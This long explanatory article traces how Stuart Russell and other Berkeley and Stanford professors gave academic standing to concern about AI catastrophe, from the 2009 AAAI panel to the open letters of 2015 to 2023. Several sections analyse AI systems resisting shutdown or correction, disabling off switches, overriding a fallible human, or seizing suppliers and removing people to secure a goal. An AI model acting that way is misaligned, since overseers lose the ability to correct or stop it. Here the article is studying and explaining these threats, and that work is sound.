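# How endorsement by Berkeley and Stanford professors gave concern about AI catastrophe academic standing

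## Who worried about AI catastrophe before professors backed the idea

Concern about AI catastrophe is the worry that machines more capable than people could do humanity enormous, perhaps irreversible harm. Mathematicians and philosophers have voiced it since the first decades of computing, but most people who built AI systems professionally gave it little attention. In 2014 Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of the field's standard textbook, began warning publicly that advanced AI with badly chosen objectives could be a disaster for humanity. Some professors at Berkeley and Stanford later signed such warnings, while others rejected them or asked for better evidence.

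An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and severe loss of humanity's power over its future. Catastrophic risk is a broader category that also includes very large harms from which humanity could recover, such as an attack that killed millions. The alignment problem is how to make an AI system pursue what people want when its stated objective may not capture it.

A tenured professor holds a permanent university post. In the United States, a new assistant professor usually works on probation for several years before senior colleagues decide whether the person stays. An emeritus professor has retired and keeps the title. In *Tenure and Research Trajectories*, Tripodi, Zheng and colleagues (2024) write that the tenure system may select productive researchers, push them to produce before the decision, and free them afterwards to try high-risk work. A tenured professor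 who takes up a disreputable topic mostly risks their reputation, whereas a junior researcher could also lose their job.

### The case before 2014

The machine learning researcher Krueger (2023) points out in *Facing AI extinction* that Alan Turing already expected machines to take control. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, proposed a mechanism. Because designing machines is an intellectual task, a machine that beat people at every intellectual task would design better machines than people can. Those machines would design still better ones, leading to what Good called an intelligence explosion. He thought the first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

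Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American writer with no university post, worked on that proviso. In 2000 he co-founded the Singularity Institute, which became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. Pueyo (2018), in *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence*, credits him with the framing that later authors adopted, in which the first superintelligence will be either friendly or hostile depending on the goals its programmers gave it. "Hostile" is slightly misleading, since the usual story involves programmers who failed to specify what they wanted, or goals that proved unstable, rather than malice. Pueyo, an ecologist, objects that this framing turns a political problem into a technical one and fails to question the economic system in which firms build AI.

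Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, gave the argument its fullest form in his book *Superintelligence*, which came out in 2014. Brundage (2015), in *Taking superintelligence seriously*, a review of the book, picks out two claims that do most of the work:

- The orthogonality thesis: more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. A machine as clever as Einstein could care only about counting blades of grass.
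- The instrumental convergence thesis: agents with very different final goals have reason to pursue many of the same sub-goals, among them staying in existence, keeping their goals intact and acquiring resources.

Together, they imply that a very capable machine with a slightly wrong goal would have reason to resist correction. Brundage repeats an example from Bostrom's colleague Stuart Armstrong, in which an AI told to keep people safe and happy might "entomb everyone in concrete coffins on heroin drips".

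Bostrom also considers how fast such a machine could arrive. He treats the growth of intelligence as effort divided by difficulty (he calls them optimization power and recalcitrance), and thinks it could surge once the system itself begins to supply most of the effort. Brundage collects doubts about this. The economist Robin Hanson argued that innovation is spread over too many people and projects for any one project to outpace the rest of the world. The researcher Katja Grace found surprisingly little evidence of a strong link between spending on a technology and its later rate of progress. The deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio suspected that AI research might stall because of exponentially growing complexity. These objections don't challenge the two theses about goals, but a slower takeoff would leave more time to notice and fix mistakes.

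Brundage notes that before Bostrom's book, the topic had appeared mostly in conference papers, wide-ranging edited volumes and books by journalists. An AI researcher could spend a career reading the field's main journals without coming across it. Bostrom held a post at a famous university, but it was in philosophy, which seems to have given him limited credibility with computer scientists.

### The AAAI panel of 2008–2009

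The field's leading figures had looked at the question once. In 2008 Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher and then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the main American scientific society for AI, commissioned a panel on the field's long-term future. AAAI asked it to address "the myths and potential realities" of public anxieties, and to consider whether guidelines or policies were needed to constrain autonomous systems. Horvitz chaired the panel with Bart Selman of Cornell. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 members, including Andrew Ng and Sebastian Thrun, both then at Stanford, but not Russell.

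The panel met in February 2009 at Asilomar, the Californian conference site where molecular biologists had debated the hazards of recombinant DNA in 1975. The panel's chairs, Horvitz and Selman (2009), played down the parallel in their interim report, *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*. The biologists had met during a moratorium on their own research, after a rush of discoveries, whereas AI researchers openly called their field's pace somewhat disappointing. Any urgency came from non-experts, whom the chairs associated with novels, films and the futurist Ray Kurzweil's predictions of a technological "singularity".

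One of the panel's three subgroups reviewed earlier writing on the intelligence explosion. Its members were generally sceptical of the explosion, of the singularity and of any large-scale loss of control over intelligent systems. They suggested telling the public about "the low likelihood of the radical outcomes" and why scientists felt comfortable. They also agreed that research on understanding and verifying the behaviour of complex systems would be valuable. Some wanted a better definition of "intelligence explosion" so that researchers could do technical work on how likely one was, even though the group was already prepared to tell the public that it was improbable.

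The report is the chairs' summary. It includes no vote, no probabilities and little of the reasoning behind the scientists' comfort, so readers cannot tell from it how many of the 25 had private doubts. Still, in 2009 a group of eminent AI researchers was willing to have it said in its name that the public worried too much.

In his undated slides *Intelligence Explosion*, Selman recalls that the warnings had come "from outside AI" and had struck people as alarmist. Five years later he saw a shift among a good fraction of AI researchers, which he attributed mainly to machine perception finally starting to work. Krueger similarly says that before the deep learning breakthroughs of 2012 he did not expect human-level AI in his lifetime. If laboratory results were already changing minds by 2014, some of the apparent effect of a famous professor's endorsement would have happened without it.

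Stanford had a more direct link to the panel. Horvitz (2014) traces the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, a long-running Stanford project on the effects of AI, back to the panel's work.

### The emailed questions

A less formal record comes from Alexander Kruel, a contributor to LessWrong, the community blog that Yudkowsky had started. Kruel emailed questions about AI risk to people he regarded as experts and posted their answers from 2011 to 2013, according to *XiXiDu's AI Risk Interview Series* (Gyrodiot, 2020). *Interview series on risks from AI* lists 36 interviewees, not all of them AI academics; Timothy Gowers, for example, is a mathematician. Only one, Nils Nilsson, is recognisably from Stanford, and none seems to have been on the Berkeley faculty.

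Nilsson was one of the founders of AI as a discipline and by then an emeritus professor. Kruel asked how likely human extinction would be *if* someone built a self-modifying AI that was not provably safe. Nilsson put it at 0.01 per cent for this century, adding "Beyond that, who knows?" He also gave even odds that by 2050 machines would do about 80 per cent of human jobs at least as well as people, and a 90 per cent chance that such a machine could make itself massively superhuman within five years. These estimates are hard to reconcile unless he thought such a machine would be easy to control or less powerful than the word "superhuman" suggests, and he did not say which.

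Even so, he thought people were less aware of the risks than they should be, and he wanted work on safe AI to start at once on a small scale and grow as human-level AI came closer. He called LessWrong's goals extremely important but said that blogs of this kind mostly reach people who already agree with them. His own reply is an example. At least two years before Russell spoke out, one of the most respected people in the field had said that the problem deserved more attention, and hardly anyone outside the blog's readership noticed.

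The other replies run from mild interest to contempt. Pat Hayes, known for his work on knowledge representation, answered the extinction question with "Zero. The whole idea is ludicrous." Tim Finin of the University of Maryland said 0.001, and Brandon Rohrer of Sandia National Laboratories said under 1 per cent; neither wanted more effort spent on the problem. David Plaisted of the University of North Carolina had long had similar questions and was surprised that people were not more concerned, but he did not worry because AI's basic problems looked so hard to him. Hector Levesque, a Canadian researcher who also worked on knowledge representation, said that the technology had fallen well short of past predictions and that concern had declined accordingly.

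Most of these reasons concern timing, and progress could overturn them. Hayes had a more fundamental objection, which was that he saw no reason why a machine would want power unless somebody set out to build one that did. The instrumental convergence thesis is an attempt to answer that objection. Hayes, Finin, Rohrer and Levesque did not address the thesis in their replies, which suggests that they had not encountered it or had not thought it worth their time.

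Kruel's series cannot show what share of the field held each view. He chose the recipients, told them he was neither a journalist nor attached to a university, and heard only from those willing to reply. Eleven recipients replied but gave no answers for publication, one because he was a roboticist "and not a futurist". Still, the emails are broadly consistent with the AAAI panel. Most of the researchers on record thought the probability low, some would have welcomed a little more research, and many felt that speculation about the far future was not their job.

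### How standing passes from a person to an idea

By 2012 people were treating AI researchers' silence as an argument against worrying about AI catastrophe, and Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell was pressing Yudkowsky's institute about its lack of expert support. The obvious remedy was endorsement, a public act such as an article, a signature or testimony by which a named person lends their standing to a claim. Sociologists have studied what happens to standing lent in this way, though mostly in other settings.

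*Managing Legitimacy* (Suchman, 1995) distinguishes three kinds of legitimacy. Pragmatic legitimacy rests on the audience's self-interest, moral legitimacy on its approval, and cognitive legitimacy on whether the thing makes sense to people or even goes without saying. AI catastrophe was weakest on the cognitive kind, because it sounded like science fiction to many researchers. *Organizational Legitimacy* (Deephouse, Bundy and colleagues, 2016), a later review that Suchman co-wrote, separates legitimacy, which is about being appropriate, from status, which is about honour and group membership. A Berkeley professor has status, but the idea lacked academic legitimacy, meaning acceptance of a question as a proper subject for serious researchers. Such acceptance doesn't require agreement on the answer, so a researcher who thinks Russell is wrong can still regard a paper on his problem as ordinary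 science.

Deephouse and colleagues also describe how the one might turn into the other. People rarely examine whether something is legitimate. They take cues from those around them and keep the resulting judgment until some event makes them reconsider. Research on international governance schemes has found that people judge an unfamiliar body by their feelings about the better-known organisations attached to it, an effect called "spillover". By analogy, people could judge an unfamiliar idea by their feelings about a well-known professor attached to it. Deephouse and colleagues write about organisations, but they allow that much of their account may apply to other things.

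*A general theory of scientific/intellectual movements* (Frickel and Gross, 2005) fits this case more closely. It covers collective efforts to advance a research programme against resistance from other scholars, and offers four propositions. Such a movement is more likely to arise when high-status intellectuals are unhappy with their field's direction. It is more likely to succeed when it can get money, jobs and prestige, when it has places to meet recruits, such as laboratories and conferences, and when it frames its ideas to fit what people in the field already care about.

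MIRI knew this theory. In July 2014 its director interviewed Frickel for the institute's website. *Scott Frickel on intellectual movements* (Muehlhauser, 2014) reports him as saying that the ideas that win are those whose champions organise support for them. The people making the case about AI catastrophe were plainly thinking about how a fringe idea becomes a field, though the interview does not prove that MIRI followed a plan.

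The theory only partly fits the history. High-status AI researchers did not start this movement, and in 2009 they were, if anything, reassuring the public. The propositions about resources, recruits and framing look more promising for the years after 2014. But as *Mechanisms and intellectual movements* (2014) argues, Frickel and Gross mostly list favourable conditions and say little about how each one works. A professor's endorsement could work through at least three mechanisms, each of which would leave different evidence.

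People who cannot judge the argument may take a professor's endorsement as a sign that the claim is sound, because someone who can judge it has done so and was worried. The best evidence for this would be an experiment in which some readers see the warning under a professor's name and others see the same words under a stranger's. Without such an experiment, one could look for people who changed their minds and gave the endorser, rather than a new AI system, as their reason. Whether the endorsement deserves to be believed is a separate question, which depends on what the professor knew that the audience did not.

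A professor's endorsement may also help bring in grants, research centres and jobs, but a grant that follows an endorsement doesn't by itself show that the endorsement secured it. Stronger evidence would be a funder's statement that the professor's involvement decided the matter, or similar proposals that failed because no such professor backed them.

Finally, the endorsement may make junior researchers feel free to work on the problem. Students and assistant professors depend on senior colleagues for supervision, references and tenure, so they have reason to avoid a topic those colleagues find ridiculous. *New academic fields as social movements*, a study of how disciplines form, finds that newcomers win over the establishment partly by persuasion and partly by keeping to the norms and standards of neighbouring fields. One would therefore expect people without tenure to write dissertations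 and papers on AI risk in ordinary computer science departments and for ordinary conferences. The most direct evidence would be their testimony that they had cared about the subject earlier but kept quiet. Kruel's correspondence contains a faint hint of this. One expert declined to answer him, citing a lack of knowledge and an unwillingness to state a firm opinion in public, but added that "in private in a bar I may be more forthcoming".

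## What Stuart Russell argued and what his standing added

In *Human Compatible* (2019), his book for general readers, Russell recalls reading a David Lodge novel soon after he moved to Berkeley in the 1980s. In the novel, a young academic confuses a panel of eminent literary theorists by asking what would follow if everyone agreed with them. It struck Russell that AI's leading figures had given almost no thought to the similar question of what would happen if they succeeded. By 2013, he says, he thought this was possibly the most important question facing humanity.

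Russell first tried out the warning in public that November, before a mostly retired audience at an art gallery in south London. He asked them to imagine that an alien civilisation had announced it would arrive in thirty to fifty years. There would be pandemonium, he said, yet people were barely reacting to the prospect of superintelligent AI, which he considered much more likely. The following spring, a newspaper article he wrote with Stephen Hawking and others brought the warning to a much larger audience.

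### "Of Myths and Moonshine"

Russell set out his reasoning more exactly in "Of Myths and Moonshine", a short comment he wrote in 2014 for Edge, a website where scientists and writers respond to one another's essays. It was part of a discussion of Jaron Lanier's essay *The Myth Of AI* (2014). Lanier, a computer scientist and musician, thought that fear of AI was a religious idea expressed in technical terms, and argued that the danger lies in the equipment that acts on the world. A swarm of cheap killer drones would be just as bad whether teenagers or an algorithm controlled it, so he considered worrying about the algorithm a distraction.

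Russell was answering the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who had suggested that the relevant advances in AI might be centuries away. He took his title from the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who in September 1933 dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms as "moonshine". The next day Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Russell admitted that the story proves nothing about AI, but he thought the case for concern needed only a convincing argument that the chance of disaster was more than infinitesimal. The story also slightly weakens any version of that case that rests on Russell's eminence, because Rutherford, the most eminent person in it, was wrong.

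The argument itself goes roughly like this:

1. AI researchers try to build systems that make better decisions. "Better" means that the expected outcome scores higher on a utility function, a formula that gives each outcome a number. A human designer presumably supplies the formula.
2. Human values are very hard to pin down, so the formula may not match them.
3. If the formula covers only some of the things that can vary, a system that maximises it will often push the rest to extreme values. People may care a great deal about some of those.
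4. Any sufficiently capable system will also try to stay in operation and acquire resources, because both help it to complete its task.
5. A very capable system with access to the internet, and through it to billions of screens and much of the world's infrastructure, could do irreversible harm.

The fourth step is the instrumental convergence thesis, which Russell illustrates in *Human Compatible* with a robot that can't fetch the coffee if it's dead. The fifth step partly answers Lanier, because much of the equipment he worried about is already connected.

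The third step is the central mathematical one, and a small example shows how it works. Suppose a factory system divides a budget of 10 units between output, x, and clean air, y, so that x + y = 10. Its designer rewards only x, so the system picks x = 10 and y = 0. The reward doesn't penalize clean air, but every unit of y means one less unit of x. If the people nearby value the two together, for example as x times y, they would choose 5 of each, for a value of 25, while the system's choice has a value of 0.

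Including clean air in the reward doesn't necessarily help. If the designer rewards x + 0.5y, moving a unit from output to air lowers the reward by half a point, so the system again picks x = 10 and y = 0. Any weight on y below 1 gives the same result, and any weight above 1 produces perfectly clean air and no output. The designer needs to capture how much people value each good at different levels, including that they care more about clean air as it gets scarcer.

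Russell wrote "often" rather than "always", and the qualification matters. If clean air cost the factory nothing, the system would have no reason to use it up. Nor is it obvious that a system with a modest target would do anything extreme. *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation*, a post on the Alignment Forum, takes up this doubt with a system that should keep widget production v at 15 and gets a score of −(v − 15)². Its expected score works out as

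−variance(v) − (average(v) − 15)².

Ordinary good management can bring the average to 15. But if production is 10 half the time and 20 the other half, the variance is 25 and the expected score is −25. The system can improve on that only by making production steadier, perhaps by building spare capacity, taking over its suppliers or removing people who might interfere. So a modest target reduces the incentive to seize control but doesn't remove it. We can't tell from the algebra how far a real system would go, because that depends on how capable it is and how consistently it maximises anything.

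### An argument from inside the field

Little of this was new. Russell credited "the more substantial arguments" to Bostrom and to Steve Omohundro, an AI researcher who had written about machines' drive to preserve themselves, and he complained that other contributors to the Edge discussion had ignored them. Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI, made the same complaint four days after Lanier's essay. *Three misconceptions in Edge.org's conversation on "The Myth of AI"* (2014) suggested that some participants probably hadn't had time to read *Superintelligence* yet, and answered them with the arguments that MIRI and Bostrom's Oxford institute usually made.

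An AI researcher could easily dismiss a reply of that kind as an outside organisation telling scientists to read a philosopher's book. Russell was describing his colleagues' daily work. He wrote that the mainstream goal of AI research, on which people were spending billions a year, was to improve decision quality whatever the utility function. He used terms familiar to computer scientists, such as utility functions and optimisation over n variables. He also rejected the arguments that researchers found silliest, which were crude extrapolations of Moore's law (the steady growth in computing power) and claims that machines would spontaneously become conscious and evil. His five steps don't depend on an intelligence explosion either. He also gave his colleagues a practical reason to care, since even fairly unintelligent machines working around people would need to have the right values.

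In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Russell uses the term "standard model" for building machines to achieve objectives that people specify. He points out that the model extends well beyond AI. Control theorists minimise cost functions, statisticians minimise expected loss, and economists model people as maximising utility. His criticism of the model applied to much of his own career, so it was hard to argue that he misunderstood AI or resented a field that had ignored him.

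Russell's standing made the argument harder to dismiss unread, though no more valid than when Yudkowsky or Omohundro made it. There is some direct testimony that his standing mattered. Judea Pearl, who won the Turing Award, computer science's highest honour, for his work on probability and causation, wrote in praise of *Human Compatible* that the book had made him "a convert" to Russell's concerns. He added that Russell was a leading authority on AI, "unlike outside alarmists and futurists". Publishers choose such comments to sell books, and Pearl had also read some 300 pages of argument, so it is hard to tell how far Russell's authority persuaded him and how far the reasoning did. Still, Pearl mentioned that authority even though he was capable of judging the reasoning himself.

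### A machine that is unsure what people want

Russell's remedy is to stop giving machines fixed objectives. *Human Compatible* proposes that a machine's only aim should be to satisfy human preferences, meaning everything people care about in how the future goes. The machine should start out uncertain what those preferences are and learn about them from how people behave. A factory system built this way that was unsure how much people value clean air would have reason to ask before using it up.

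The clearest formal case is *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), which Russell wrote with his Berkeley colleagues Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan and Pieter Abbeel. The paper describes a robot that is considering an action. The robot can act without human oversight, for instance by disabling its off switch, it can switch itself off, or it can announce its plan and wait for a human to allow the action or switch it off. The robot's goal is to do what is best for the human, but it isn't sure what that is.

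Suppose the robot thinks that the action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4.

- If it acts at once, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2.
- If it switches itself off, the value is 0.
- If it waits, a well-informed human allows the action when it is good and stops it when it is bad. The expected value is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = +6.

So the robot leaves its off switch alone, although nobody has programmed it to obey. The human knows something that the robot doesn't, and the switch lets the robot benefit from that knowledge. The result holds for any numbers, because a choice made after learning the facts is on average at least as good as the best choice made without them. But the benefit depends entirely on the robot's uncertainty. A robot that was sure the action was worth +10 would expect +10 whether it waited or not, and even a tiny chance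 of the human wrongly stopping it would lead it to act without waiting.

### When the human is wrong

People do make mistakes, and this is the most obvious objection to the scheme. Suppose the human misjudges the action with probability e, equally often in both directions. In the example above, the value of waiting falls from 6 to 6 − 14e, so waiting is still best unless the human is wrong more than about 43 per cent of the time. That is quite forgiving. It becomes much less so as the robot grows more confident that the action is good:

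| Robot's probability that the action is good | Best value without waiting | Value of waiting for a perfect judge | Human error rate above which waiting is worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0 (switch off) | 6 | 43% |
| 90% | 7 (act) | 9 | 18% |
| 99% | 9.7 (act) | 9.9 | 2% |

A robot that is 99 per cent sure will override a person who is wrong one time in twenty. If its confidence is justified, that is the right decision. Russell accepts this, and has used the example of a self-driving car with a small child on board. Nobody would want the child to be able to shut the car down on a motorway.

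The problem arises when the robot's confidence isn't justified. Its estimate of the human's error rate may be wrong, or its designers may have left the human's real preferences out of the possibilities it considers, in which case no amount of evidence will lead it to them. Ryan Carey's *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2018) showed that such mistakes by programmers can remove the robot's incentive to accept shutdown, even though an off switch is most useful when the designers have made a mistake.

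Russell replies, in a chapter of *Human Compatible* called "Complications: Us", that the machine must learn how people err as well as what they want. When the Go champion Lee Sedol lost to the program AlphaGo, he played moves that guaranteed his defeat, but it would be absurd to infer that he wanted to lose. A machine with a decent model of human limitations would infer that he was trying to win but couldn't calculate far enough ahead.

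This seems right as far as it goes, but it replaces one hard specification problem with another. Somebody who keeps smoking may enjoy it more than they value their health, or may want to stop and be unable to, and their behaviour alone doesn't show which. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved in 2018 that even a preference for simple explanations isn't enough to separate people's wants from their mistakes. So people have to give the machine some assumptions about human psychology from the start. Those assumptions may be easier to get right than a complete list of human values, and they can be loose enough to keep the machine cautious. Russell's case depends more on that hope than on the theorem about off switches.

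Russell dismisses the objection that a machine has nothing to align with because humans disagree about values. When the magazine Noema published an essay making this argument, he complained that it was a straw man, as Noema's *Human-Compatible AI* reports. In his scheme, the machine tries to predict what each person would prefer, and can keep a separate model for each, without adopting anyone's values.

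An AI system that learns human preferences, as Russell proposed, must still decide what to do when those preferences conflict, and some researchers doubt that preferences are the right basis for alignment. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) groups Russell's work with several other methods that assume a reward or utility function can represent what humans want. It proposes instead aligning an AI system with standards suited to its social role, such as that of an assistant, much as people expect a doctor to meet the standards of medicine rather than maximise each patient's satisfaction.

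### The textbook, and its other author

Journalists usually introduce Russell by mentioning *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, the book he wrote with Peter Norvig. According to the publisher's note in *Human Compatible*, over 1,300 universities in 118 countries use the textbook. Despite that reach, its history suggests that it did not give Russell an unrivalled way to spread his concern.

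The first edition of *Artificial Intelligence*, in 1995, ended with a section called "What If We Do Succeed?", which raised the possibility of good and bad outcomes and, as Russell says, reached no firm conclusion. The third edition, dated 2010, was more explicit. Wikipedia's *Existential risk from artificial general intelligence* quotes the textbook's warning that superintelligence "might mean the end of the human race". In the preface to the third edition, Russell and Norvig thank Yudkowsky and Omohundro for helpful comments, but they also thank well over a hundred other people, many of whom had no such worries.

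This edition appeared within months of the AAAI panel's reassuring interim report. Over 1,000 schools had used the book by then, yet the warning made little difference to the field's opinion. One likely reason is that the discussion of risk was in chapter 26 of 27. According to the preface, each chapter takes about a week and a one-semester course can use a selection, so students could pass the course, and lecturers could teach it for years, without reading that chapter. Those who did read it would have found extinction on a list of possible concerns, not described as an author's main concern.

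In the fourth edition, published in 2020, Russell and Norvig moved the subject to chapter 1. They explain the standard model and then say that it is probably wrong in the long run, because it assumes that people can give the machine a complete and correct objective. Their example is a self-driving car. Any trip carries some risk from other drivers, so a car with safety as its only goal would never leave the garage. The designer has to trade safety against progress and decide how much the car may annoy other drivers, and nobody can write down all these trade-offs in advance. They call this the value alignment problem. Pearson's page for the edition lists safe AI among the new topics, next to privacy, fairness and the future of work. Russell had been giving warnings for six years by then, so the change looks more like a result of the subject's growing acceptance than a cause of it.

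Norvig put his name to that criticism of fixed objectives, but this doesn't commit him to Russell's view of the danger. He was Google's director of research in 2014 and later became a fellow at Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence. He signed the 2015 open letter on research priorities for AI. In "Design Machines to Deal with the World's Complexity", his answer to Edge's annual question that year, he objected that I. J. Good's intelligence explosion makes a fetish of intelligence by treating it as a single superpower. He wrote that he had spent an hour thinking about the Middle East without finding a solution, and was fairly sure that a machine thinking a thousand times faster wouldn't have found one either. He added that some problems are provably too hard for any amount of cleverness, because no computer could finish the calculation.

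Russell and his textbook coauthor, Peter Norvig, agreed that badly specified objectives are a real technical problem, but differed on how much power superior intelligence would bring. Saying that both fear extinction wrongly counts Russell's endorsement as Norvig's too.

Russell answers a related argument from the writer Kevin Kelly, who holds that intelligence has so many dimensions that "smarter than humans" means nothing. Chimpanzees beat people at some short-term memory tasks, so on this view humans aren't smarter than chimpanzees. In IEEE Spectrum's *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*, Russell replies that this is little comfort to the chimpanzees, who survive only because humans allow it. His reply works against Kelly. Norvig's point is narrower, because a machine could be far more capable than people and still fail at many things. The question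 is whether it would fail at taking control from humans.

### From warning to research topic

Long before his warnings, Russell had worked on a technique that his remedy would need. In 2000 he and Andrew Ng, later a Stanford professor and a member of the AAAI panel, published an ordinary machine learning paper on inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program watches an agent's behaviour and infers what reward it is pursuing. In 2016 Hadfield-Menell, then a doctoral student, worked with Russell, Abbeel and Dragan to extend the technique to cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which a person and a robot share a goal that only the person knows. NIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences, accepted that work, and their paper *The Off-Switch Game* appeared the following year at IJCAI, a leading general AI conference. Russell also founded the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial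 Intelligence (CHAI) at Berkeley in 2016, with a grant from Open Philanthropy.

Because the Berkeley computer scientists had used a formal model, other researchers could correct it. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) dropped the original assumptions that the robot's beliefs follow a bell curve and that human mistakes follow one convenient formula, calling both typically unrealistic. It showed that, for any beliefs and any pattern of human error, the robot's choice depends on five statistics. The paper grew out of a MIRIx workshop, one of a series that MIRI supported, so people close to the outsiders' institute were now improving a Berkeley theorem. An Australian research grant paid for part of the work.

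*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), which Russell co-wrote, removes a more important assumption, that the human knows everything the machine knows. Without that assumption, a machine that shares the human's goals may sometimes do best by avoiding shutdown, even if the human is perfectly rational. Letting the two communicate a little can, surprisingly, make the machine defer less. This seriously limits the original result, because the machines that worry Russell most would know much that people don't. The paper cites classic papers in statistics and economics, but also a page on "fully updated deference" from Arbital, a website that Yudkowsky helped to create. The page concerns a machine that has learned all it can about people's preferences and so has no further reason to defer to them. In 2009 a computer scientist would have had trouble citing such a page in a serious paper.

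All this shows that the topic became respectable. Russell's part in that is easier to trace in academic research than in public debate, because he recruited the students and wrote some of the papers. But it doesn't show that his remedy works in the systems that companies sell. Developers have usually trained chatbots by collecting people's ratings of answers, fitting a reward function to those ratings and training the model to score well on it. The objective comes from people, as Russell wants, but developers then train the model on it much as they would on any other fixed target.

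### What Russell says in 2026

Russell's standing has grown since 2014. The Royal Society elected him a Fellow in 2025, according to his World Economic Forum profile. He is still known chiefly for his textbook, though. When he testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, PC Gamer ran the headline *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI*.

Russell's language has become more urgent. In February he warned that the race between AI companies could end in human extinction, as Bove (2026) reports in *Big Tech execs playing 'Russian roulette' in the AI arms race*. In June he said that humanity was losing control of AI, according to the German report *KI-Experte Russell warnt vor Auslöschung der Menschheit* (2026).

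In October Russell told The Information, a technology news site, that he had first used the term "alignment" for AI's goals in 2014 and now regretted it. InternetUA's *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо* ("Fully aligning AI with human interests is impossible", 2026) reports that he regrets it because people take the term to mean building machines that know exactly what humans want, which he thinks is unattainable. He was commenting on OpenAI's decision to hold back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, over fears that its goals didn't match human interests. He saw such a mismatch as the predictable result of the standard model. His own phrase from 2014, "provably aligned with human values", had probably encouraged the misreading.

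The larger change is in what he asks of governments. In "Of Myths and Moonshine" he wrote that nobody in the field wanted regulation of basic research, which he thought infeasible and misdirected. Now he wants states to certify models before they go on the market, as they do passenger aircraft, and he criticised a proposal from Anthropic's leadership to slow development instead. Strictly speaking, the two positions are compatible, since certifying products doesn't regulate research. But in 2014 he expected the field to solve the problem by changing its own goals, and he no longer seems willing to wait for that.

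In November Russell gave an interview to the Estonian broadcaster ERR, mostly about misuse. He said that open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, could within a year pose a threat comparable to putting weapons in billions of hands, because users can strip out the safeguards and get help with biological weapons. He suggested building an unremovable lock into computer chips. Daily Baltic's *Russell warns open-weight AI could put weapons in billions of hands* (2026) also reports him saying that chatbots learn to please their users, even when that means getting the facts wrong. His solution was still to build machines that are uncertain about their goals, but he added that a machine that lacks information should put humanity's interests ahead of the individual user's.

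## What professors signed in the open letters and principles of 2015 to 2023

The open letters Russell signed changed in the same way as his views on regulation. In January 2015 he joined a call for more research. In March 2023 he signed a letter calling on companies to stop training their most powerful models for at least six months. Two months later he signed a one-sentence statement that named extinction as a risk. Many AI researchers who signed the 2015 letter did not sign the later two.

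Signing is the easiest way to endorse something, so the wording matters a lot. A person who signs a call for research on making AI "robust and beneficial" hasn't said that AI could kill everyone, even if its writers think so.

The counts below have to rely on the titles next to the names. They include anyone at UC Berkeley or Stanford whose title is professor, of any rank and in any department, and leave out students, fellows and research staff. They treat full and associate professors as tenured, and list assistant and emeritus professors separately. Rank is a reasonable guide to tenure, but some full professors at Stanford hold teaching and clinical posts on renewable terms.

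### The research letter of January 2015

Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, and several others founded the Future of Life Institute in 2014. The University of Washington's *UW's Calo, Weld advocate research for 'robust, beneficial' artificial intelligence* (2015) describes it as a volunteer organisation that wanted to lessen existential risks. But the institute's first open letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), doesn't mention extinction, catastrophe or superintelligence. It says that AI's potential benefits are huge, that ending disease and poverty is "not unfathomable", and that researchers should find out how to get these benefits "while avoiding potential pitfalls".

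Signatories agreed that such research was important and timely, and that researchers could start on parts of it straight away. Somebody who thought AI catastrophe was a fantasy could agree with both claims because they wanted safer self-driving cars. The letter also says that the wish to maximise AI's benefit to society motivated the AAAI panel of 2008–09. The panel's subgroup on loss of control had generally doubted that it would happen. An attached document, which Russell helped to write, discussed how people might lose control of superintelligent machines, but it too recommended only research.

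The Cambridge Centre for the Study of Existential Risk reported over 70 signatories on 11 January in *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), and named Russell first. AAAI's magazine reprinted the letter later that year as *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), with an editor's note that nearly 7,000 people had signed, many of them AAAI Fellows. The total has since passed 11,000. Elon Musk, who also signed, gave the Future of Life Institute money to fund such research.

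The institute's list of prominent signatories has one Berkeley professor, Russell. It also lists Itamar Arel as a professor of computer science at Stanford, although he spent most of his academic career at the University of Tennessee. Signatories supplied their own descriptions. The list has more students than professors from the two universities: Paul Christiano and Nick Hay at Berkeley, and Jacob Steinhardt at Stanford. Other Berkeley and Stanford professors may well be among the thousands of less prominent signatories.

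The Future of Life Institute (2016) calls a signature "verified" if it has been in direct contact with the person or has found a public declaration of signing. It says that every published signature, verified or not, has also gone through an email check, spam and duplicate filters, and a staff review. An unverified signature is therefore not necessarily doubtful, but an email check shows only that someone controls an address, not that they hold the post they claim.

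### The Asilomar principles of 2017

Two years later the institute invited academics and company researchers to Asilomar, where the AAAI panel had met in 2009. The Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017) explains how they agreed on a text. Staff collected opinions from published reports, condensed them into a list of principles, and revised it after surveying the people who were coming. At the conference, small groups criticised the principles and wrote new ones, sometimes in several competing versions. The institute then polled all the participants on each version and kept the 23 principles that at least 90 per cent supported.

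The institute had chosen the guests, so this figure doesn't show what the whole field thought. It also applies to each principle separately, so support for the full list could have been well below 90 per cent. If a different tenth of the room had rejected each of ten principles, nobody would have accepted all ten, though such an extreme split is very unlikely.

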